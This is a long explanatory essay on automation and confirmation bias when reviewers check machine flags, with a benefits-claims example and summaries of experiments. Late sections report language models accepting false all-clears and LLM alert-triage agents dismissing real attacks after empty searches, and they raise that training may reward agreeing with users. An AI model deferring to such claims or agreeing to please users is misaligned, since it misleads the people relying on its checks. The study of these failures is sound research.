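Positive weights support the flag and negative weights count against it. In the earlier example, a discrepancy in the documents has a weight of 0.47 and a matching employer's record has a weight of −2.20. A flagged claim starts at −1.00, the logarithm of its odds of 180 to 490. If the findings are independent, the reviewer can add the three numbers to get −2.73, which corresponds to a 6% chance that the claim is irregular.

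The office would have to calculate the weights for the right group of claims. A new address has a weight of 2.30 among all claims but only 0.08 among flagged ones. If the screen displayed 2.30 to a reviewer who already knew about the flag, it would encourage her to count the flag twice.

The screen also can't list evidence that isn't in the office's data. If nobody has called the landlord, his answer won't appear in either list, but the lists could still give the reviewer the impression that she has seen both sides.

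### One favourable test and one disappointing one

Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of them. Some participants saw its prediction along with the evidence for and against it. Others saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no prediction. Another group saw the evidence on the predicted price without being told which price that was.

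| Display | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right ones | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence on the predicted price, not named | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Displaying the evidence on every answer made people much less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong and slightly less likely to agree when it was right. If reviewers of the 670 flagged claims responded the same way, they would wrongly refuse about 101 fewer honest claimants and miss about 12 more irregular claims. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the change would be worthwhile at these rates when more than about one flag in four is wrong. An office whose flags were right 90% of the time would do better to keep the recommendation.

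The evidence on display can be misleading. For one house, it strongly favoured a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high. Many wrongly flagged claims would present the same problem, because the display draws on the same data that produced the classifier's error.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people in Germany read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. Some had no help, and the others had one of four kinds of help from a simple statistical model. In the evaluative AI group, participants could click one button for the evidence that the income was above the median and another for the evidence against.

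Kornowicz scored their estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person earns more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person does earn more than the median and 0.64 if not, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
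|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| All evidence on screen | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the scores did not differ significantly. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true effect on the Brier score, compared with no help, probably lies between an improvement of about 0.01 and a worsening of about 0.07, so a large benefit in this task is unlikely. People also spent about ten seconds longer on each estimate.

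One reason may be that the model could not help much, since it scored 0.178 on these cases. Another is that only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round, whereas Le and colleagues showed theirs on the screen from the start. Their result shows that evidence on every answer is better than a recommendation, but they had no group working without help, so they could not test whether it is better than no help.

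Afterwards, Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided. People without help mentioned an average of 3.1 of the individual's characteristics, and people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The list of evidence may have replaced some of the second group's own reading. This would be a serious drawback in a benefits office, where the best evidence for the claimant may be in a letter that the list leaves out.

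Benk and Miller's word puzzles gave similarly discouraging results. People who saw evidence without a recommendation took the longest and were no more accurate. But Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made in large numbers, and Kornowicz set only four problems because the proposal is meant for infrequent, important decisions. A reviewer with hundreds of files has less time to explore each one.

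### Arguments for both answers

A system can also argue each side in words. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, tested this with 192 people and OpenAI language models from 2023. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had chosen the right one for three of each person's four questions.

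Participants first gave their own answer and said how sure they were. Half then read an argument by the model for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely, knowing it was usually but not always right, and could change their answer afterward.

People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who began undecided would therefore end up 74% sure of the model's answer instead of 83%. Those who had read both arguments also did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the analysis found no significant benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

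The arguments did not clearly help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People in both groups moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and the arguments did not significantly widen that gap. The simplest explanation is that the arguments made people less willing to follow the model in general. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion with no clear change in sensitivity.

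The Brier scores were significantly worse with both arguments, at 0.376 against 0.329. (Researchers calculate this score in more than one way, so these figures are not comparable with Kornowicz's.) People's first answers were right only 55% of the time, so staying closer to them made the scores worse. For example, if one person is at first 20% sure of the model's answer and another is 80% sure, the smaller shift leaves them 42% and 92% sure, and the larger one 55% and 95%. If the model is right three times in four, their average Brier score, calculated Kornowicz's way, is 0.26 after the smaller shift and 0.23 after the larger one.

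When only 27% of flags are right, the order reverses, and the smaller shift scores 0.42 while the larger scores 0.47. Presenting both arguments would therefore probably help more in the benefits office than it did in this experiment, even if it only made reviewers more sceptical of every flag.

Some participants caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In 20 others, the model argued for the right answer this time.

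### Judging before seeing the flag

An office can also delay the flag. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test in which people had to decide before seeing an AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. Le and colleagues report that such measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but also lowered trust in the system. According to Kornowicz, making people wait for the answer or ask for it did not improve their decisions overall.

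Later results are also mixed. Le and colleagues describe a study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton that found no significant difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI's answer first. In other studies, radiologists who judged first used the AI's advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were.

A reviewer's reluctance to change her first judgment does more harm when the flags are more accurate. In the earlier example of a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the classifier's, only 12% of the flags on claims she had not found suspicious were right, so she should nearly always keep her first judgment. A radiologist using a highly accurate program should change her mind more often.

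Miller objects that even when the recommendation is delayed, the reviewer eventually sees one answer and the reasons for it, with no help in exploring the alternative. After seeing the flag, a reviewer who had approved the woman's request may search the file again for whatever she missed and find the nearly empty bank statement.

Recording reviewers' first judgment before they see the flag also helps the office, because a supervisor can then find every claim they would have paid but refused after seeing the flag. If a reviewer cites new evidence from the file for her refusal, the flag may have helped her. If she cites only what she had already read, the flag probably made her reinterpret it or accept weaker evidence.

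### Hiding the flag altogether

DWP hides the flag throughout the review, which can stop it from influencing how reviewers search for evidence, how they interpret it and how much of it they require. But DWP also mixes in low-risk requests, which add work.

If the office in the example adds one unflagged claim for each of its 670 flagged ones, it doubles the number of files to review but adds only one or two irregular claims. Blind reviewers also lose the information in the flag. About 14% of the claims in the mixed queue are irregular, compared with 27% of the flagged ones, so these reviewers should require more evidence before refusing any claim.

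The effect on the flagged claims follows from the signal detection model used earlier, with a sensitivity of 1.68 and both mistakes equally bad:

| Reviewer | Irregular claims refused (of 180) | Claims in order refused (of 490) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the flag, requires the right amount of evidence | 108 | 37 | 84% |
| Does not see the flag | 71 | 13 | 82% |
| Sees the flag, requires too little evidence | 162 | 167 | 72% |

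Hiding the flag lowers an ideal reviewer's accuracy by about two percentage points. Accuracy is still ten points higher than when reviewers see the flag and become too ready to refuse. But reviewers miss far more irregular claims when the flag is hidden than in either of the other cases, so an office that considered a missed fraud much worse than a wrong refusal might not accept this design.

Some forensic laboratories instead use blind verification, in which a second examiner compares the two prints without knowing what the first one decided. The first verdict can't bias the second, although both examiners may still make the same mistake if the prints look alike. Adding people doesn't by itself guarantee less bias. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

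A benefits office could save time by sending only accepted flags to a second reviewer. If the first reviewer accepts 90% of the right flags and half of the wrong ones, the second has 407 claims to check. Suppose the second reviewer is equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and the office refuses a claim only if both accept the flag. Wrong refusals then halve, as in the earlier example, but missed irregular claims rise from 18 to 34.

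The second reviewer needs other claims mixed into her queue to stay blind. She should also do her own search, because a file containing only what her colleague chose to collect could mislead her even if she never sees his decision.

### Telling reviewers that the flag may be wrong

Vicente and Matute tested short warnings in three experiments that used a fictional medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, and an AI labelled each sample positive or negative. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the majority was only 60%. These made up 10 of the 60 samples that participants judged with its help. In one experiment, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it said that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

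| Experiment | Errors without warning | Errors with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students, "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% |
| 198 people, general warning | 30% | 17% |
| 243 people, general warning | 35% | 32% |

The table counts errors only on samples that the AI got wrong. The last difference was not statistically significant. In that experiment, people who read the warning but had no AI made errors on only 4% of these samples, so most of the AI's influence remained despite the warning. Across the two experiments with the general warning, errors fell by a precision-weighted average of about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 16.

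The wording of accuracy information may matter. In the first experiment, some students read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to "20% wrong". They made errors on 20% of these samples, a rate that did not differ significantly from that of either other group. People who had no information about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they still copied many of its mistakes.

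In the last experiment, after the AI was switched off, people who had used it with a warning made errors on 15% of the same kind of sample, compared with 24% for those who had used it without one. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. The support for this conclusion is fairly weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly. Only the group without a warning did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI.

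In these tasks, all the evidence was in one picture, so a warning only had to make people look at it properly. A benefits reviewer might need to look elsewhere for evidence. Kupfer and colleagues measured where people looked when they could choose among several pages. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, picked the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

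Some participants read that similar systems had made errors, and were instructed to check all the relevant information. Others read that they were legally responsible for checking the dashboard's assessment and would have to explain their choices. A control group read neither message.

For the first job, people with the error warning opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail on applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, the only significant increases were in their use of transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about personality. The dashboard's mistakes were visible on the background pages, so people probably did some of the extra checking in the wrong place.

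People with the warning did not choose significantly more of the best applicants. They selected 4.39 of the best five for each job, while the control group selected 4.10 for one job and 4.46 for the other. Both groups scored so high that there was little room for improvement. But people with the warning rated their own decisions higher than the control group did, at 4.26 compared with 3.72 on a five-point scale. A reviewer who has opened more documents may likewise feel more confident in her decision without having found anything that could prove the flag wrong.

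The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that being in an experiment may have made everyone feel responsible. They also suggest planting errors in a system and pointing out the ones people miss. This fits the finding by Manzey and colleagues that people who saw a program fail were much less likely to follow its later mistake.

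### Asking what would be there if the flag were wrong

A general instruction to be careful leaves reviewers to work out what to do. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty judge research on whether it deters murder. Asking them to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but it helped to ask whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

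An office could apply this by having reviewers answer two questions before they decide: what would we expect to find if this flag were wrong, and did we look for it? For the woman who moved to a new town, a reviewer might write that an honest claimant would have a landlord who could confirm the move and an employer whose pay record matched her claim. The reviewer would then phone both and write down what they said.

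The first half of the question supplies the alternative that a flag leaves out, much as the figures for both the Glom and the Fizo did. The second half asks the reviewer to search, so if she has written "landlord" but hasn't called him, she has to admit that she didn't look.

In the claims example, suppose a reviewer would otherwise refuse all 389 claimants whose documents contain a discrepancy, though 245 of them are entitled to the money. The question prompts her to ask each employer for its pay record, and she refuses only when it doesn't match. If the two findings are independent among honest claims and among irregular ones, she refuses about 25 honest claimants instead of 245, and 130 irregular claims instead of 144. She makes 389 enquiries to prevent 220 wrong refusals, fewer than two enquiries for each one.

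The benefit would be much smaller if the reviewer chose a poor check. For example, she might write that an honest claimant would have a valid identity document, and then find one. She would learn almost nothing, because people with irregular claims have them too. For common types of flag, the office could supply a few checks it knows to be informative and leave space for others. Otherwise, reviewers under pressure may write the same answer in every file.

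The office should require an answer in the box before either decision. If the box appeared only when a reviewer clicked "Dismiss", the extra typing would discourage dismissals, as it discouraged corrections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. If the box appeared only when she clicked "Confirm", she might pay some irregular claims to avoid it. She should also fill in the box before she reads the file, because afterwards she could easily describe whatever she had happened to look at as the test.

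None of the experiments in this section tested such a question on flags. Lord and his colleagues studied people's own firm beliefs, while a reviewer may believe a flag less firmly or not be thinking about it. A closer parallel is a study of diabetes prediction by Li and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026). They found that adding guided reflection to an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate.

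### Matching the remedy to the error

Many of these remedies make people reject more of a machine's advice, which isn't always an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When 73% of flags are wrong, even rejecting more of them at random reduces mistakes, so an office can't judge a remedy by the drop in accepted flags.

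The table compares what the remedies could do for a reviewer of flags. The claim counts come from the invented examples, which make different assumptions about the reviewer, so the counts show the size of each trade-off but can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Error it could reduce | Added work | Right flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against | Seeing only the data that support the flag | None to about 10 seconds a case | 24% rejected, against 18% |
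| Arguments for both answers | Following the machine too readily | Reading two arguments | Some, as people also move less towards right answers |
| Judging first | Letting the flag colour the first reading | A second decision on each file | More if the reviewer ignores good flags |
| Hiding the flag | One-sided search and reading, too low a criterion | One extra file per flag | 109 missed, against 72 |
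| Blind second review | Mistakes that the two reviewers don't share | 407 second reviews for 670 flags | 34 missed, against 18 |
| Warning | Hardly checking | A few seconds | None detected |
| Required question | One-sided search | 389 enquiries for 670 flags | 50 missed, against 36 |

To choose well, an office needs to know which error its reviewers make. If they accept flags after ten seconds, a warning or a required first judgment is easy enough to try at once. If they spend half an hour on a file but never contact anyone who could clear the claimant, they may respond to a warning only by rereading the same documents, so the required question is more likely to help.

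Hardly any of these remedies would help a reviewer who opens the right document but doesn't take in what it says. Hiding the flag might help if she misreads documents because she expects them to support it. The required question could also help if she had to copy down what she found. For example, the students who misreported the nitrogen flow to Manzey and colleagues would have been much less likely to miss the contradiction if they had had to enter the reading next to the one they would expect if the diagnosis were correct.

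## Reviewing with a language model, and language models as reviewers

When a reviewer checks a flag with a search engine or an AI assistant, the wording of her query can skew what she finds. If she searches for "signs of benefit fraud recent move", she will get pages about signs of fraud. If she asks an assistant why the request looks suspicious, it will probably list reasons for suspicion. She could read every result carefully and still miss reasons to think the request is legitimate.

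### How beliefs shape a search

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this problem with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as the health effects of caffeine and then wrote search terms for learning more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. The share that did ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

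The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had written their search term to confirm a belief, and excluding that 8% barely changed the result. This fits Nickerson's view that the bias is mostly unwitting.

The search terms people choose explain only a little of why their beliefs survive a search. Leung and Urminsky had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine before and after using Google. Half used their own search term and the others searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones with a coefficient of 0.64 among people who used their own term and 0.55 among the others. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for about 0.045 of the 0.64.

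### When the flag becomes the query

The search term mattered much more when the researchers chose it. These experiments are also closer to flag review, because somebody else supplied the idea being tested. People told to search for the health benefits of caffeine later rated its effects at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for those who searched for the risks and 4.43 for those who searched for both. Beliefs on five other topics also shifted towards the assigned term. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

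Leung and Urminsky also tested whether the search term changes how people read the results. They showed 251 people the same balanced page but told them it came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. The three groups' beliefs did not differ significantly, so the large shifts probably came from what the searches returned. A study of this size could have missed a small effect on reading. Unlike a flag, a randomly assigned search term also gives people no reason to expect either answer.

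A reviewer who copies the flag's wording into a search could get one-sided results, even if she reads them with an open mind. A list of suspicious signs from an AI assistant is weak evidence if the assistant would often produce a similar list for a file with nothing wrong in it.

A brief mention of the other side may not help much. In another study, people read ChatGPT's answers to one-sided queries. The answer about the benefits of caffeine also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People's beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which query's answer they had read. The study used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model that is now several years old.

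Searching twice did not help either. But when the researchers asked people, before they searched for the benefits or risks of caffeine, how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term, the gap between the benefits and risks groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87. This is some support for asking reviewers, before they open the file, what they would expect to find if the flag were wrong.

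Leung and Urminsky had more success by changing the results. They built two chatbots and had 793 people ask one of them how age affects mental abilities. They instructed one chatbot to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives. People who used the second held more positive beliefs afterwards (3.98 against 3.40) and found its answers just as useful. But the researchers measured how much beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a balanced answer could mislead people.

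The equivalent in a benefits office would be an assistant that looks for innocent explanations whenever a reviewer asks about suspicious ones. Some search tools already broaden queries in this way. Leung and Urminsky found that an AI-assisted version of Bing rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons", though not consistently.

### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

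More time to search might correct a one-sided start. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions were like those in the first study, where some people read arguments for both answers. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct 75% of the time.

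After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. They moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones, so they had learned something. But they ended up with the right answer 74% of the time, while copying every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75% without the research, which took about 16 hours.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's reasoning. In one question, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". According to GPT-4's reasoning, both options began with a correct translation of "At the funeral, I" but used different words for crying. A person who looked up the opening words could confirm that part of the reasoning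 without learning which option was right.

Good research should on average lower people's confidence in a wrong answer, so an increase suggests that something went wrong. People may have searched one-sidedly, or they may have found the same web pages that GPT-4 learned some of its mistakes from. Anyone who treated those pages as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. Giving other people the opposite answer to the same questions could help separate these explanations. If they also became more confident in the answer they were given, the web pages alone could not be responsible.

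Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the research questions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The questions made no significant difference among the other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer.

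The guidance reduced how far people moved towards GPT-4's right answers but not how far they moved towards its wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert. An office that asks an assistant to suggest checks on its own conclusion may get similarly poor suggestions.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have made people's results more alike without making them better on average. The evidence for this is weak, because the group had only ten people and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

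The version of GPT-4 used dates from June 2023. A current model would probably get more of these questions right and suggest better checks, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which models argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models and so made more mistakes.

Conversing with an AI may not correct people's beliefs either. Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, report that confirmation bias remained strong in people's overall beliefs, and that neither using an AI nor getting guidance on prompting it made a significant difference. The AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information. The study is still in progress, so these preliminary findings don't rule out a benefit.

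### A language model that checks another program's notes

An organisation could also have a language model check the flags. Software companies already do this with static analysis programs, which examine code without running it and report likely defects. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models detect when such a program is wrong. They used C and C++ functions in two versions, one with a known security flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. The model had to decide whether each version was vulnerable, using notes that listed risky operations and the checks that protected them.

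Liu and Gao replaced some of the true notes with false ones. Flawed code got a false all-clear, a note that the missing check was there. Repaired code got a false alarm, typically a note that a check was missing or did not protect the operation. Reading the code was enough to refute either kind of note. The table shows the share of functions each model judged correctly.

| Model | Flawed code: true notes | Flawed code: false all-clear | Repaired code: true notes | Repaired code: false alarm |
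|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

The false alarms, equivalent to wrong flags, did not lead the models to confirm them. Deepseek-chat typically went to the flagged line, found the check and cleared the code. The false all-clears hurt performance more, at least for deepseek-chat. Deepseek-v4-pro's performance fell by a similar amount, but that result rests on only 29 functions and was not significant. Deepseek-flash and qwen-plus called most code vulnerable whatever the notes claimed, so an all-clear was less likely to mislead them.

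Liu and Gao wrote down a prediction that seven more models would show the same asymmetry, then tested them. False all-clears significantly reduced flaw detection in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven models. The researchers published their prediction only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify when they wrote it.

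In its answers, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false all-clears. Yet when the researchers asked it to verify each claim in a separate request, it could refute 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false all-clears. Liu and Gao favour the explanation that a claim that something is missing prompts the model to look for it, while a claim that it is present gives the model a reason to move on. They acknowledge that showing a check is absent may also be harder than finding one that exists.

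The model was also too ready to reject alarms, rejecting 45% of the true concerns in the same test. A reviewer with these rates who checked the 670 flagged claims would reject 387 of the 490 wrong flags, but also 81 of the 180 right ones. Only about half of the flags the reviewer accepted would be correct.

The wording of a flag might therefore affect how people check it too. A reviewer who reads "Recent change of address" may look only for confirmation of the change, while one who reads "No employer record supports the stated wages" may look for a record that would count against the flag. Liu and Gao tested only language models reading code, so the effect on people would need its own experiment.

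### Separate checks and stronger instructions

Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Presenting all-clears as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on wrongly cleared code from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, the same change raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. Liu and Gao had picked this instruction because it did best of four on the first set, and they conclude that picking it this way had exaggerated its effect. Printing the line of code that a note cited also didn't help, even though the line contradicted the note.

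Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. The model first compared every claim with the code, then audited the code in a second request that listed the refuted claims as refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave a false all-clear, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant. In earlier trials, deleting the refuted claims instead of listing them helped deepseek-chat only about half as much.

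### Searches that find nothing

In these tests the model was given all the code it needed, but reviewers of computer security alerts have to search for evidence, and most alerts are harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, a set of 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of network activity. Of these, 225 (18%) came from an attack. The model could search the recorded activity before dismissing an alert or passing it to a human analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, and each missed at least 40% of the attacks.

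The model often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When it used ReAct, a method in which the model reads the result of each search before choosing the next, it dismissed 98.6% of attacks if none of its searches found anything and 30.3% if at least one did.

Across the five methods, the model dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks after finding nothing. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same share as among all the alerts, so dismissing the same number at random would have worked just as well. Finding nothing is evidence against a flag only if the search would probably have found something had the flag been right. For example, a benefits reviewer who searches a fraud register under a misspelt name will find nothing, and should not count that in the claimant's favour.

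### A second model to challenge the first

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents, copies of the model with different instructions. One searches for evidence and commits to a conclusion. A challenger sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed only 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and passed on 12 harmless alerts.

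In one case, an alert reported that a user had logged in to an email account. The first agent found seven successful logins in three minutes and was 95% confident of an attack. The challenger pointed out that every login had succeeded, that all came from the same internal address, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The first agent had also matched the alert to a known attack technique, but any successful login would match it. The judge dismissed the alert.

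The judge overruled the first agent 31 times, and each time the agent had mistaken a harmless alert for an attack. Without these corrections, the system would have forwarded 43 harmless alerts instead of 12. But the judge never reversed the first agent's dismissal of a real attack. The large drop in missed attacks therefore came from the first agent, which had different instructions from the five earlier methods and had far fewer searches that returned nothing.

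The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Who took part | Attacks caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts passed on (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent only | 50 | 5 |
| First agent and challenger, who decides | 51 | 9 |
| First agent and judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

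Removing the judge made the results significantly worse, because the challenger passed on too many harmless alerts when it had the final say. Removing only the challenger made no significant difference to the results and more than halved the text the model had to process. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a separate judge than for a dedicated challenger.

The attacks may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught more attacks than the three agents did, with no false alarms. The researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped the system recognise patterns like these. Its results on a second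 recording, with different attacks, are more reassuring, since it caught 19 of 20 attacks and passed on two harmless alerts.

### Whether to call this confirmation bias

The term "confirmation bias" fits most of these failures poorly. A model that reads an alarm and then looks for a check that would refute it is doing the opposite of searching only for supporting evidence. A model that dismisses an attack after an empty search is also deciding against the flag. Accepting a false all-clear without checking it is closer to automation bias, the comparison Liu and Gao make. But that comparison describes only the model's behavior, and the causes may differ. A tired reviewer may skip a check to save effort, while a language model may skip it partly because its training rewarded agreement with users, a possibility Liu and Gao raise but do not test.

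A model could instead show confirmation bias towards its own first conclusion. Two of the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested had the model review its own decisions, and the results do not look like confirmation bias. With the first method, the model changed 95 decisions, mostly from dismissals to referrals to an analyst, and 79 of the 95 went from right to wrong. Most of these 95 changes came without new evidence, so the model was rereading the same material and reaching a worse conclusion. With the second method, it changed 157 decisions, about equally in both directions, and 132 of them went from right to wrong.

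The email login is the best candidate for confirmation bias, because the first agent treated ordinary activity as a sign of attack. But it might have judged seven quick logins suspicious even without the alert. Researchers could find out by giving the model the same records with and without the alert. This test is easier to run on a model than on a person, who may remember the case the second time.

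The model's written reasons would not establish whether it showed confirmation bias, since they may not reflect what determined its answer. A record of its searches would be more useful, because it shows what the model tried to find. Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search, but their analysis counts how many searches the model made and how many found something. It does not count how many could have found evidence against the alert.
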